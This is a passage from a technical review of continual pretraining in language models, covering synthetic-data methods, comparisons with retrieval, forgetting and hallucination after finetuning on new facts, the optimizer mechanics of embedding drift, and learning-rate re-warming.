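| None (base model) | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| The documents themselves, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

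The synthetic questions contained slightly more of the tested answers than the Active Reading texts did, so coverage does not explain the difference. Lin and colleagues attribute it to variety, since the Active Reading texts about a given document repeated each other less. The gain also did not depend on having a stronger model write the texts. The 8-billion-weight model scored 66.3 percent after training on its own texts and 62.3 percent after training on texts written by a 70-billion-weight model.

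When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, recall of the original facts dropped sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate thirtyfold and making general pretraining text a large part of the mixture. They then used this recipe to train a model on all of Wikipedia, making four passes over 1 trillion synthetic tokens and 1 trillion general ones. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, above the 17.1 percent of a Llama model with 405 billion weights. But the update took 8 trillion tokens, more than the whole pretraining of Olmo 3 7B.

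*Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports that with earlier methods, the benefit shrinks as the amount of synthetic text grows, and that using a stronger model to generate the text does not fix this. Mixing synthetic documents with synthetic questions scaled better, as did a rewriting method that makes the documents more varied.

### Compared with supplying the documents

The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, which supplies facts without changing the model's weights. When the user asks a question, a search system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested both approaches on the same questions, tuning the retrieval system separately for each model.

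| Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5 |
| Trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2 |
| Base model with retrieval | 60.4 |
| Trained on EntiGraph text, with retrieval | 62.6 |

Training alone achieved about 80 percent of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two added only 2.2 points over retrieval alone. This was an easy case for retrieval because the questions named the article and author, and the search system found the right article for 99.6 percent of them. On the company filings, the base model with the right document in its prompt also did far better than any trained model without it. *Synthetic Mixed Training* likewise found that earlier synthetic methods did worse than retrieval, and that combining its own training with retrieval worked best.

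Retrieval also makes changing facts easier to update, because someone can replace the document. Training makes more sense when searching is slow or expensive, or when the answer depends on connecting many documents that no single search would return together.

### A decade of web pages in order

Keeping a general model current is a larger task than teaching it a fixed set of documents, because new text keeps arriving and some of it contradicts the old. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 114 monthly collections of web pages, dated May 2013 to July 2024, from the public archive Common Crawl. The collections total 2.9 trillion training tokens, and each experiment used a sample of them. In the main runs, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 110 billion tokens from the first month and about 2.9 billion from each later month, for a total of 440 billion.

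The comparison was with seven models trained from scratch, with cutoff dates roughly two years apart. Each was trained on text from every month up to its cutoff, and training all seven took 1.16 trillion tokens in total.

Li and colleagues tested several learning-rate schedules. The simplest raised the learning rate to the same peak within each month and then lowered it, and this worked best when the peak was a thirtieth of the original peak. Another schedule also reduced the peak from month to month. For replay, one rule gave half of each month's training to new text and split the rest equally among all earlier months. A second gave every month so far an equal share, which left less than 1 percent for new text by the end.

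The table shows loss in nats relative to the model retrained in July 2024; lower is better. "Older pages" is the average over all months before each checkpoint's date, and "current pages" is the loss on pages from the checkpoint's own month.

| Method | Older pages | Current pages |
|---|---|---|
| New text only, same peak each month | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| New text only, falling peak | 0.058 | −0.002 |
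| Half old text, same peak | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half old text, falling peak | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month, falling peak | −0.003 | 0.050 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

When half its training text was old and its peak learning rate fell over time, the continually trained model matched the series of retrained models on older pages and beat them on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation. The retrained models did poorly on current pages because the newest one could be two years out of date.

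The saving applies to someone who wants an up-to-date model throughout the decade. Someone who needs only one model, in July 2024, could have retrained once. That took 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual run, and the retrained model scored 50.6 on a set of 22 general tests, against 49.3 for the continual model trained with half old text and a falling peak learning rate. When the continual run was also limited to 220 billion tokens in total, its loss on older pages was 0.025 nats higher than the retrained model's.

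### Outdated or forgotten?

Old text did not help on every subject. The next table gives the loss on material from the model's own period, again relative to the July 2024 model. The runs in all three columns use the same peak learning rate each month.

| Subject | New text only | Half old text | Equal share for every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics questions | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |
| Manual of NumPy, a numerical library from 1995 | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
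| Programming questions on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Manual of PyTorch, a machine learning library from 2016 | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

Mathematics changes little, and the early web pages contained the most useful text about it. Models trained only on new text got better at NumPy until about 2016 and then forgot much of it. Most of the old text was written before PyTorch existed.

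The usual measure of forgetting is the rise in loss on old pages, which includes increases that occur because the model has correctly learned that a fact has changed. Suppose a page from 2015 names a company's founder and its chief executive, who has since left. If the updated model assigns a lower probability to the executive's name, it may have learned that someone else now runs the company, whereas a lower probability for the founder's name means it has forgotten something that is still true.

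To partly separate facts that were still true from facts that had changed, Li and colleagues compared successive versions of Wikipedia and measured loss only on proper nouns, separately for changed and unchanged passages. When half the training text was old, the loss on passages from the model's own period fell from 0.031 to 0.027 for unchanged passages and rose from 0.026 to 0.029 for changed ones. Old text thus helped slightly with what was still true and hindered slightly with what had changed. Lowering the learning rate from month to month, without any old text, did better on both, with losses of 0.022 on unchanged passages and 0.023 on changed ones. Models often did best on a given month's Wikipedia text only after training on web pages from years later, presumably because those pages repeated the same facts and so acted as replay.

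Loss on names is still an indirect measure. Li and colleagues looked for tests that score correct answers, but the results at this model size were too noisy to use. A direct test would be to ask the model who runs the company now and who ran it in 2015. A model that gets only the first question right has lost some history, and one that gets only the second right has not learned the update.

### New facts can cause false answers elsewhere

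An update can also worsen a model's answers to questions that the new material doesn't cover. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then finetuned the model on sets of questions and answers with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

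The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Once it did learn them, its other answers got worse, in a nearly straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts, respectively, that the model has learned by that point, and accuracy is in percent. After 50 passes over a set made up entirely of unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 55.8 percent of the questions it had reliably got right before. After 50 passes over known facts of intermediate reliability, it correctly answered 97.5 percent of them.

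Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm, but the model that stopped early learned few of the new facts. Replacing the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know" kept accuracy steady at 61.8 percent on the questions the model chose to answer, which were 56 to 59 percent of the total. These remedies suit a developer who wants to teach the model a task, but they don't help one who wants it to learn the facts.

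Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training the model on answers for which it had no basis taught it to give such answers in general. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen and Llama models but challenged this explanation. They taught a model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. If the model were learning to guess, both kinds of name should have done the same harm. With a million new facts, however, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points and the identifiers by at most 4, although the model learned both sets perfectly.

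With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 for two kinds of mixed names, and 10.3 for realistic names. The loss was larger the more closely the base model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities. The forgetting therefore seems to be caused by similarity, so that learning where Bergadena is disturbs what the model has stored about Milan. Real new facts are usually about things with ordinary names, so the small loss for identifiers offers limited reassurance.

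The forgetting was largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model when its predictions moved away from those of a copy saved early in training. Accuracy on the old facts then fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty. Penalties on changes to the weights, including elastic weight consolidation, helped much less.

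Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the mix of new and familiar facts also matters. When every training fact of one type was new, such as every person's university, accuracy on familiar facts of that type fell by more than half. A small number of new facts did much more harm if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same type. The model also attended less to the person's name, as one would expect from Wang and colleagues' account if the model was recalling facts badly. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing in existing knowledge only partly prevents the damage, which sets in quickly while the model is still slowly learning the new facts.

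Gekhman, Kaplan and Dang mainly studied finetuning on short questions and answers, and training on raw text may have different effects. The best hint comes from Yang and colleagues, who asked their models to summarize the books from memory. As the summaries got longer, the model trained on the original text made many more false claims, while the EntiGraph model made only a few more.

### How concepts are learned, interfere and fade

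In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (January 2026), Yao, Li and colleagues looked inside the models and also found interference between similar items. They took 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", and facts about them, and gave each concept an invented name. They trained GPT-2 Large (about 0.7 billion weights) on these facts and then on unrelated biographies. They measured learning as the rise in the model's raw score for the right answer during the first stage, and forgetting as its fall during the second.

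For each concept, they then extracted a circuit, a small set of the model's internal connections that by itself preserves at least 70 percent of the model's performance on that concept. To find it, they ranked the connections by estimated importance and kept the top ones. Circuits became denser early in learning and then stabilized. During the later training on biographies, density rose briefly and then declined.

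Concepts with denser circuits tended both to improve more and to fade more, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.46. Randomly built networks gave correlations near zero. In three newer models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the density correlations were between 0.33 and 0.42. These correlations are modest, since one of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in rank. Yao and colleagues also report that the model forgot most the concepts it had learned best. Part of this may be an artefact, because both measures use the score at the end of the first stage. A concept whose score happens to be high then will seem both well learned and badly forgotten.

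Their result on similarity is firmer. They trained the model on each concept together with 100 others that were either very similar or very different in meaning. GPT-2 Large gave the right answers an average probability of 0.58 when the other concepts were similar and 0.76 when they were different. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.78 and 0.89, so similarity still caused interference in the larger model, but less of it. The interference persisted when the concepts had no words in common.

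Circuit measurements can also help choose what to replay. Yao and colleagues taught GPT-2 Large recent real-world facts and then trained it on biographies, while replaying the training examples for 1 percent of the concepts it had learned before. The model answered 22.5 percent of the questions about the old facts correctly when they replayed the concepts with the densest circuits, 11.8 percent when they picked concepts at random, and 1.9 percent without replay. When they replayed half of the old concepts, the choice mattered much less (86.5 percent for the densest circuits and 82.5 percent for random picks). They tested this only on GPT-2 Large.

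Wang and colleagues' theory may explain why replay protects facts better than a penalty on changing the weights. In their simplified network, training on new text alone eventually makes the predictions depend only on that text. A penalty like elastic weight consolidation slows the approach to that state but hardly changes it. The penalty could preserve what the network knows about a token only if every weight connected with that token were important, which they consider unrealistic for a model storing many facts. Replay does change the final state, because the network still has to predict the old facts. In their experiments with small models, the penalty likewise delayed the loss of the original biographies without preventing it. For the same amount of replay, using one old biography for every person gave more protection than using two for half of them.

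## Why does training on new text overwrite old knowledge?

A language model uses the same weights to predict text about court rulings, recipes and Korean news, so a change that improves one prediction alters many others. Without replay, nothing in a training step counteracts a change that worsens the model's predictions on old text.

Marek and colleagues show this with a model of 2 million weights. They taught it four tasks on three-digit numbers, one after another: addition, reversing the digits, sorting them, and addition modulo 1000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks fell sharply each time the model learned a new one. When they mixed in examples of the earlier tasks, sampled from the model itself, it could still do all four. The model therefore had enough capacity for every task, and it forgot because the training objective didn't include the old ones.

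### When gradients conflict

For a single small step of plain gradient descent, the effect on an old passage is approximately

change in L_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

where L_old is the loss on the old passage, L_new is the loss on the new text and η is the learning rate. The dot multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the step helps the old passage as well. If it is negative, the two texts pull the weights in opposite directions and the old loss rises.

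In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on questions it had answered incorrectly and checked which of the questions it had answered correctly it then forgot. They ranked the known questions whose gradients opposed those of the training questions by the strength of that opposition. Forgetting was concentrated in the top third.

### Distance and curvature

At the end of pretraining, the gradients of individual passages still point in various directions, but they largely cancel out in the average over all old text. The formula above then predicts almost no change in the average old loss. To see why that loss rises anyway, one has to include the next term of the approximation, known as a Taylor expansion:

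L_old(θ + Δθ) − L_old(θ) ≈ ∇L_old · Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Here L_old is the average loss on old text, θ stands for the weights before the update, and Δθ lists how much the update changed each one. H, the Hessian matrix, describes the curvature of the old loss. It has a row and a column for every weight, and its entry Hᵢⱼ states how fast the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The expression Δθᵀ H Δθ is shorthand for the sum of Hᵢⱼ Δθᵢ Δθⱼ over all pairs of weights. If the old gradient is near zero, the first term drops out:

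forgetting ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived this for small image classifiers. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply it to language models and split it into two factors:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (length of Δθ)² × (curvature in the direction of Δθ)

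Suppose the old loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A change of length 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5 nats, while the same change in the flatter direction raises it by 0.005. Doubling the length quadruples both increases. Two updates of the same length can therefore raise the old loss by very different amounts. The penalty in elastic weight consolidation has the same quadratic form, but it keeps only the diagonal entries of the Hessian H, estimated by the Fisher information, and so ignores interactions between weights.

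Mirzadeh and colleagues also give an upper limit on forgetting, which is half the update's squared length times the curvature in the direction where curvature is highest. An update reaches this limit only if it points exactly in that direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, so most random changes do far less harm, but training updates do not move in random directions. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) reports that networks starting from the same trained state forgot very different amounts depending on the second task, which the curvature at the starting point cannot explain by itself. In the earlier example, where a model forgot real cities after learning invented ones with similar names, the update may have moved in a direction of high curvature.

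The approximation assumes that earlier training ended near a minimum of the old loss and that the update is small. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) supports the first assumption for the models it studied, using their training losses and the size of their gradient updates. Watts and colleagues tested the approximation as a whole on models with 60 million weights, which they finetuned on code. It was accurate at low finetuning learning rates, but it increasingly overestimated forgetting at higher rates and was less accurate for models pretrained for longer. It is therefore more useful for explaining why the direction and distance of an update matter than for predicting how much forgetting a large update will cause.

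*Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) proves that, if the approximation holds, an update avoids forgetting only by moving in directions where the old loss is flat. In earlier measurements that it cites, a trained network's loss was nearly flat in most directions, which leaves many directions for learning new text. But these directions may not lead to a good solution for the new text, and a network that has already learned a lot may have few of them left.

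### When the model is full

Marek and colleagues studied models with little capacity left to store new information. Other researchers have estimated that a language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can store 1.5 to 3 megabytes, however much text it is trained on.

Small models trained on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving did not reach a low loss on both languages with any mixture, so even a model that sees both from the start has to give up some ability in one language to get better at the other. The two models described earlier, which learned Spanish under a penalty for changed predictions, had 6 million weights each. The one that lost no English had seen about 120 million tokens before learning Spanish (20 per weight), and the one that had to trade English for Spanish had seen about 100 billion (17,000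 per weight). The strength of the penalty determined how much of one language the second model gave up for the other.

Further runs varied training length and model size separately. Among models of the same size, those pretrained for longer forgot more by the time they reached a given loss on Spanish. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models still had not reached the target after 100 passes through the Spanish text.

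A lack of capacity may not be the only reason these models forgot more. Longer pretraining also makes a model's loss on old data more sensitive to changes in its weights, as a later section explains. Marek and colleagues inferred capacity from model size and pretraining loss rather than measuring how much information the weights held.

Today's large models are probably further from this limit. By the token counts given earlier, Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 870 tokens per weight before post-training, and the largest K2-Horizon model on about 45. But according to Marek and colleagues, some small models built to be cheap to run have been trained on up to 60,000. In a separate series of runs that switched from general web text to mathematics, including old text in the objective reduced forgetting much more than using a larger model did.

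### Tokens that the new text never uses

Neither curvature nor capacity identifies which weights do the damage. Han and colleagues traced a large part of it to one layer. After reading a passage, the model summarizes it as a list of numbers h, called the hidden state. The output layer holds a similar list wₜ for every token t in the vocabulary, called its output embedding. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score for each token, and then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Writing pₜ for the probability of token t, the gradient for its output embedding is

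(pₜ − 1) h if t is the token that actually comes next

pₜ h if it is any other token

Training moves weights against the gradient. The embedding of the correct token therefore moves toward h, which raises that token's score in similar passages. Every other embedding moves away from h.

When a model trains on purely Korean text, an ordinary English word is never the correct next token, so at every position training pushes the word's embedding away from the current hidden state. In mixed text, the word is sometimes correct, and training then pulls its embedding toward the hidden state. Each push in Korean text is tiny because the model already gives the English word a very low probability there. But hidden states in Korean text have much in common, so the pushes point in nearly the same direction and add up.

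With plain gradient descent, such small gradients would hardly move anything. Adam, on which the AdamW optimizer is based, changes this because it divides each weight's gradient by that weight's usual gradient size:

step = η × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, normally 10⁻⁸. If the gradients vary in sign, they cancel in m and the step is small. If the gradient is always g, then m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the step size is η × |g| / (|g| + ε), where η is the learning rate. For g = 10⁻⁷, this is η × 10⁻⁷ / (10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁸), or about 0.91η. With ε = 10⁻⁴, it is about 0.001η. The table gives the step as a fraction of the learning rate.

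| Constant gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.00 | 0.91 |

With the usual setting, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ produces almost the same step as a gradient 10,000 times larger. When Han and colleagues tracked two Pythia models for 120 steps, the weights with the smallest gradients covered about two-thirds as much distance as those with the largest. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, they covered about twice as much distance as those with the largest. They also moved in much straighter lines.

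The final weights also fit this account. In three models trained on Korean, 66 to 81 percent of the squared movement of the absent tokens' output embeddings was in a single shared direction. For equally large samples of frequent tokens, the figure was 3 to 13 percent. By contrast, a token's input embedding, which represents the token when the model reads it, changes only when the token occurs.

### Freezing one part at a time

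To test whether changes to particular weights caused the forgetting, Han and colleagues repeated the training with selected weights frozen at their original values and measured how much less the model forgot. Each run used 40 million tokens of Korean and no old text. The table shows the percentage of forgetting that each freeze prevented. "Small" means weights with the smallest typical gradients, and "other" means everything except the embeddings. Within each model, the runs in the first three columns froze equal numbers of weights.

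| Model | Output embeddings, small | Input embeddings, small | Other weights, small | Other weights, larger gradients | Learning lost with the last freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 | 2.6 | 11.2 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 | shared with output | 12.3 | 26.8 | 36.3 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 | −1.0 | 4.4 | 25.5 | 1.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 57.0 | 13.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 43.8 | 23.8 |

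Freezing the output embeddings with small gradients prevented 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. Freezing the same number of weights elsewhere prevented much less forgetting.

Freezing the output embeddings of rare tokens can prevent much of the forgetting without reducing what the model learns. Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting occurs in these embeddings, but their results are less clear-cut. In three of the five models, freezing other weights with larger gradients prevented even more forgetting, although in most models this was a much larger group of weights. When those weights were frozen, the model usually learned much less Korean, because they also store what it is learning.

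### Predicting the damage by counting tokens

If absent tokens cause the damage, counting them before training should indicate the risk. Han and colleagues define vocabulary deficiency as the percentage of positions in held-out old text whose next token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. This percentage depends on the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so Pythia and Qwen have different values for the same data. Forgetting is measured in nats, and the Pythia-410M figures are the ones given earlier.

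| New text | Deficiency, Pythia | Forgetting, Pythia-410M | Forgetting, Pythia-1.4B | Deficiency, Qwen | Forgetting, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 33.9 | 0.043 | 0.056 | 50.6 | 0.026 |
| Code | 55.9 | 0.080 | 0.083 | 52.5 | 0.181 |
| Korean | 63.2 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 61.3 | 0.626 |

Within each model, the subject with the higher deficiency always caused more forgetting. However, the Korean runs used higher learning rates than the others. When Pythia-410M trained on code at the Korean rate, it forgot 0.325 nats, so the learning rate accounts for much of the gap between code and Korean. Each model was also tested on only three subjects. Across ten combinations of models and data, the rank correlation between deficiency and forgetting was 0.60, below the 0.7 the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for success. Counting tokens can help compare possible training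 sets for one model, but it does not predict how much that model will forget.

### A larger ε for the output layer

As a remedy, Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer only, which requires no old data or extra computation. Typical values of √v in that layer were between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. With the higher ε, most of the layer's weights therefore moved less than a thousandth as far as the learning rate would allow. Embeddings of tokens common in the new text receive larger gradients, so they can still move.

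The change was tested on eight models trained on Korean. In seven of them, with 410 million to 12 billion weights, it removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting. With the change, OLMo-2-1B forgot 0.69 nats instead of 1.14, and Qwen2.5-0.5B forgot 0.20 instead of 0.63. The largest model, Pythia-12B, forgot only 0.10 nats without the change and 0.035 with it. None of the seven learned less Korean on average over the main runs.

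Two other ways of keeping the embeddings of rare tokens from moving had nearly the same effect in most models. One froze the output embeddings of tokens that occurred fewer than 1,000 times, and the other updated an embedding only when its token was in the current batch. This supports the explanation, because the three methods have little in common except that they limit this movement.

A larger ε also reduced the drop in test scores. Pythia-6.9B averaged 65.9 percent on five general tests before training on mathematics. Afterwards it averaged 62.7 percent with the usual ε and 65.4 percent with a larger one, though the larger value here was 10⁻⁵ and the training data included 1 percent old text.

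The remedy failed or fell short in several cases:

- Pythia-160M, the eighth model, collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it, forgetting 3.1 nats. A larger ε made this 22 percent worse. At lower learning rates, the same change removed more than 70 percent of the forgetting.
- Across six runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, the reduction ranged from 5 to 47 percent. Two of the six gained little and also learned less Korean.
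- The change has to be in place during training. Removing the shared movement from the output embeddings afterwards recovered less than 5 percent of the forgetting, apparently because other changes made during training had already compensated for part of it.
- It applies only to optimizers that rescale each weight separately, as Adam does. Muon, a newer optimizer, does not.

When new text uses familiar vocabulary, few tokens are absent from it, and in tests on such text little of the forgetting came from the output layer. Han and colleagues finetuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions and responses, and on KoAlpaca, its Korean counterpart. With Alpaca, freezing the output layer prevented less than 3 percent of the forgetting in the two Pythia models. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each token's hidden state separately after attention has combined information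 across tokens, prevented 28 to 45 percent in the three models but reduced learning by 4 to 15 percent. With KoAlpaca, the larger ε in the output layer again helped, preventing 30 to 43 percent of the forgetting with little or no loss of learning.

In another test, on the English set, using the larger ε for everything except the embeddings removed about a third of the forgetting in both models. Qwen learned as much as before, but Pythia-1.4B learned 6.7 percent less. Holding an unused token's embedding still doesn't reduce learning, because the new text doesn't contain that token. Weights in the middle of the network are used for both old and new material, so holding them still can limit what the model learns.

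### Disagreements about the location

Earlier studies linked forgetting to other parts of the network. In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) froze or trained one part of a translation model at a time while adapting it from news to subjects such as law. Freezing the output layer reduced forgetting without making the model worse at the new subject, and Han and colleagues later found the same. But when Gu and Feng trained only one type of layer, training the feed-forward layers led to the best performance on the new subject and also the most forgetting.

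In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a model facts about invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. Yet even at the end of the training on new people, briefly finetuning the model on half of the old questions let it answer about 96 percent of the other half. The model still had the facts but had stopped using them properly when asked.

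Zheng and colleagues traced this to the layers nearest the input, including the input embeddings. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent. The other methods they tried without stored data reached at most 22 percent. When Han and colleagues froze the lowest six layers of Qwen during training on Korean, forgetting got slightly worse and learning fell by 11 percent. The two results can both be right. The invented people in Zheng's experiment all had biographies in English and questions in the same format, so the new data probably contained most of the tokens that the old answers needed.

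Experiments on models that read both images and text provide more evidence that the feed-forward layers matter. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in a row, including counting and reading clocks. The table shows changes in percentage points, with learning on each skill measured right after the model was trained on it.

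| Part trained | Gain on the new skills | Change on eight general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Feed-forward layers, except their final matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |

The final matrix of a feed-forward layer writes that layer's result back into the hidden state. Zhu and colleagues suggest that changing this matrix makes the model favor certain answers regardless of context. After learning to count, the model put numbers into ordinary picture captions, and the probability it gave to number tokens in captions closely tracked its drop in performance on the general tests (rank correlation 0.84). It could still recognize what was in the pictures. Training only the feed-forward layers leaves the output embeddings fixed, so the drift that Han and colleagues describe did not cause this damage.

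Training the attention layers can also cause forgetting. Another model, LLaVA-NeXT, lost 7.7 points on the general tests when only those layers were trained. Han and colleagues trained Pythia models on Korean instructions and found that freezing the attention layers prevented 43 percent of the forgetting in Pythia-410M and 30 percent in Pythia-1.4B, with almost no downside. They don't explain this result.

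Different changes to a model's weights can have the same effect on its predictions, which may be part of the reason these studies disagree. For example, training can lower the score of every English word by moving the words' output embeddings or by shifting the hidden states. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, therefore analyse changes in a model's outputs rather than in its weights. They derive a formula that predicts the forgetting before any training on the new task. It is exact when only a final linear layer is trainable and a local approximation otherwise. The formula implies that forgetting is concentrated in a few directions of change in the outputs, and that a penalty on weight changes can miss these directions.

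### Hidden facts and erased facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a shift shared by all hidden states can also make old facts inaccessible without erasing them. They trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. The cities, employers and other answers for group A came from one half of a list, and those for group B came from the other half. They then finetuned the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new ones. It then partly recovered, although the finetuning data contained no facts about group A, and later declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves of the list, recall declined slowly without first collapsing.

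Palit and colleagues explain the three phases with a two-layer network:

1. Questions of the same type produce similar hidden states. Early in training, all the new facts require answers from one half of the list, so the updates push every hidden state, old and new, in the same direction. Group A's answers lose out.
2. The network rescales each hidden state to a fixed size, so a larger common shift leaves less room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift gets in their way too. Training then reduces it, and many old facts become accessible again.
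3. Each old fact also undergoes a small change of its own. These changes accumulate and gradually erase it.

In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the scores of group A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, when the new facts were random details about invented people. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, the old facts did not recover on their own. They suggest that the common shift stayed useful here because the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix in the model's layers restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model recall fewer of the new facts.

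Han and colleagues tried a similar edit that failed, but they changed different weights, the output embeddings, after training on a language full of unfamiliar tokens. In Palit and colleagues' two-layer network, the output weights for the old answers hardly moved. This may be because they used plain gradient descent, which does not enlarge tiny gradients as Adam does.

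## How do the learning rate and the length of earlier training affect forgetting?

Under the approximation in the previous section, an update causes more forgetting when it moves the weights further and when the old loss curves more steeply in that direction. The learning rate of the update largely determines how far the weights move. The curvature depends on the base model, including how long it was pretrained and how far the learning rate had fallen by the end of pretraining.

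Developers usually lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak or less by the end of pretraining, because this reduces the loss. Continued pretraining at that low rate protects old knowledge but slows new learning. Raising the rate again, called re-warming, speeds up both learning and forgetting.

### Re-warming a finished model

Ibrahim and colleagues measured this trade-off on models with 405 million weights. They first pretrained the models on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed collection of mostly English text, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0003 and fell to 0.00003. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages. They added no text from the Pile to this second stage.

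Two of the five schedules kept the learning rate constant, one at the low final value and one at the old peak. The other three raised it to half the old peak, the old peak or twice the old peak, then lowered it to a tenth of that value.

The model kept at the low rate forgot the least. It also learned the least German, although it learned the new English text better than the model kept at the old peak rate. The three models whose rate rose and then fell learned both the German and the new English text clearly better than either constant-rate model. Among those three, a higher peak rate led to slightly more learning and more forgetting.

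Re-warming the learning rate to its old peak and then lowering it gave the model a final loss of 2.50 nats on the English text in SlimPajama and 1.11 on German text, better than models trained from scratch on the same collections (2.53 and 1.17). But loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 2.44 after training on SlimPajama, a 31 percent increase in perplexity, and to 3.56 after training on German, which quadrupled perplexity. In a model with 10 billion weights, training on SlimPajama raised loss on the Pile only slightly less, by 0.23 nats instead of 0.27. Re-warming therefore solved the problem of slow learning, but replay was needed to limit the forgetting.

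The length of the learning-rate warm-up had little lasting effect. Ibrahim and colleagues tried warm-ups of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 percent of the planned training steps. Models with shorter warm-ups learned and forgot faster at first, and the loss briefly spiked when there was no warm-up. After 50 billion tokens, all four models were nearly alike.

Some of the forgetting occurred even without new kinds of text. When the researchers re-warmed a model and continued training it on the Pile, its loss on unseen Pile text rose by up to 0.1 nats at the old peak learning rate and 0.2 at twice that rate, and it was slow to recover. The corresponding rises during training on SlimPajama were 0.35 and 0.45.

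Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to such loss curves, using models with 106 million to 1.7 billion weights:

loss = (loss if the text had not changed) + B (1 − (1 + E S)^−β)

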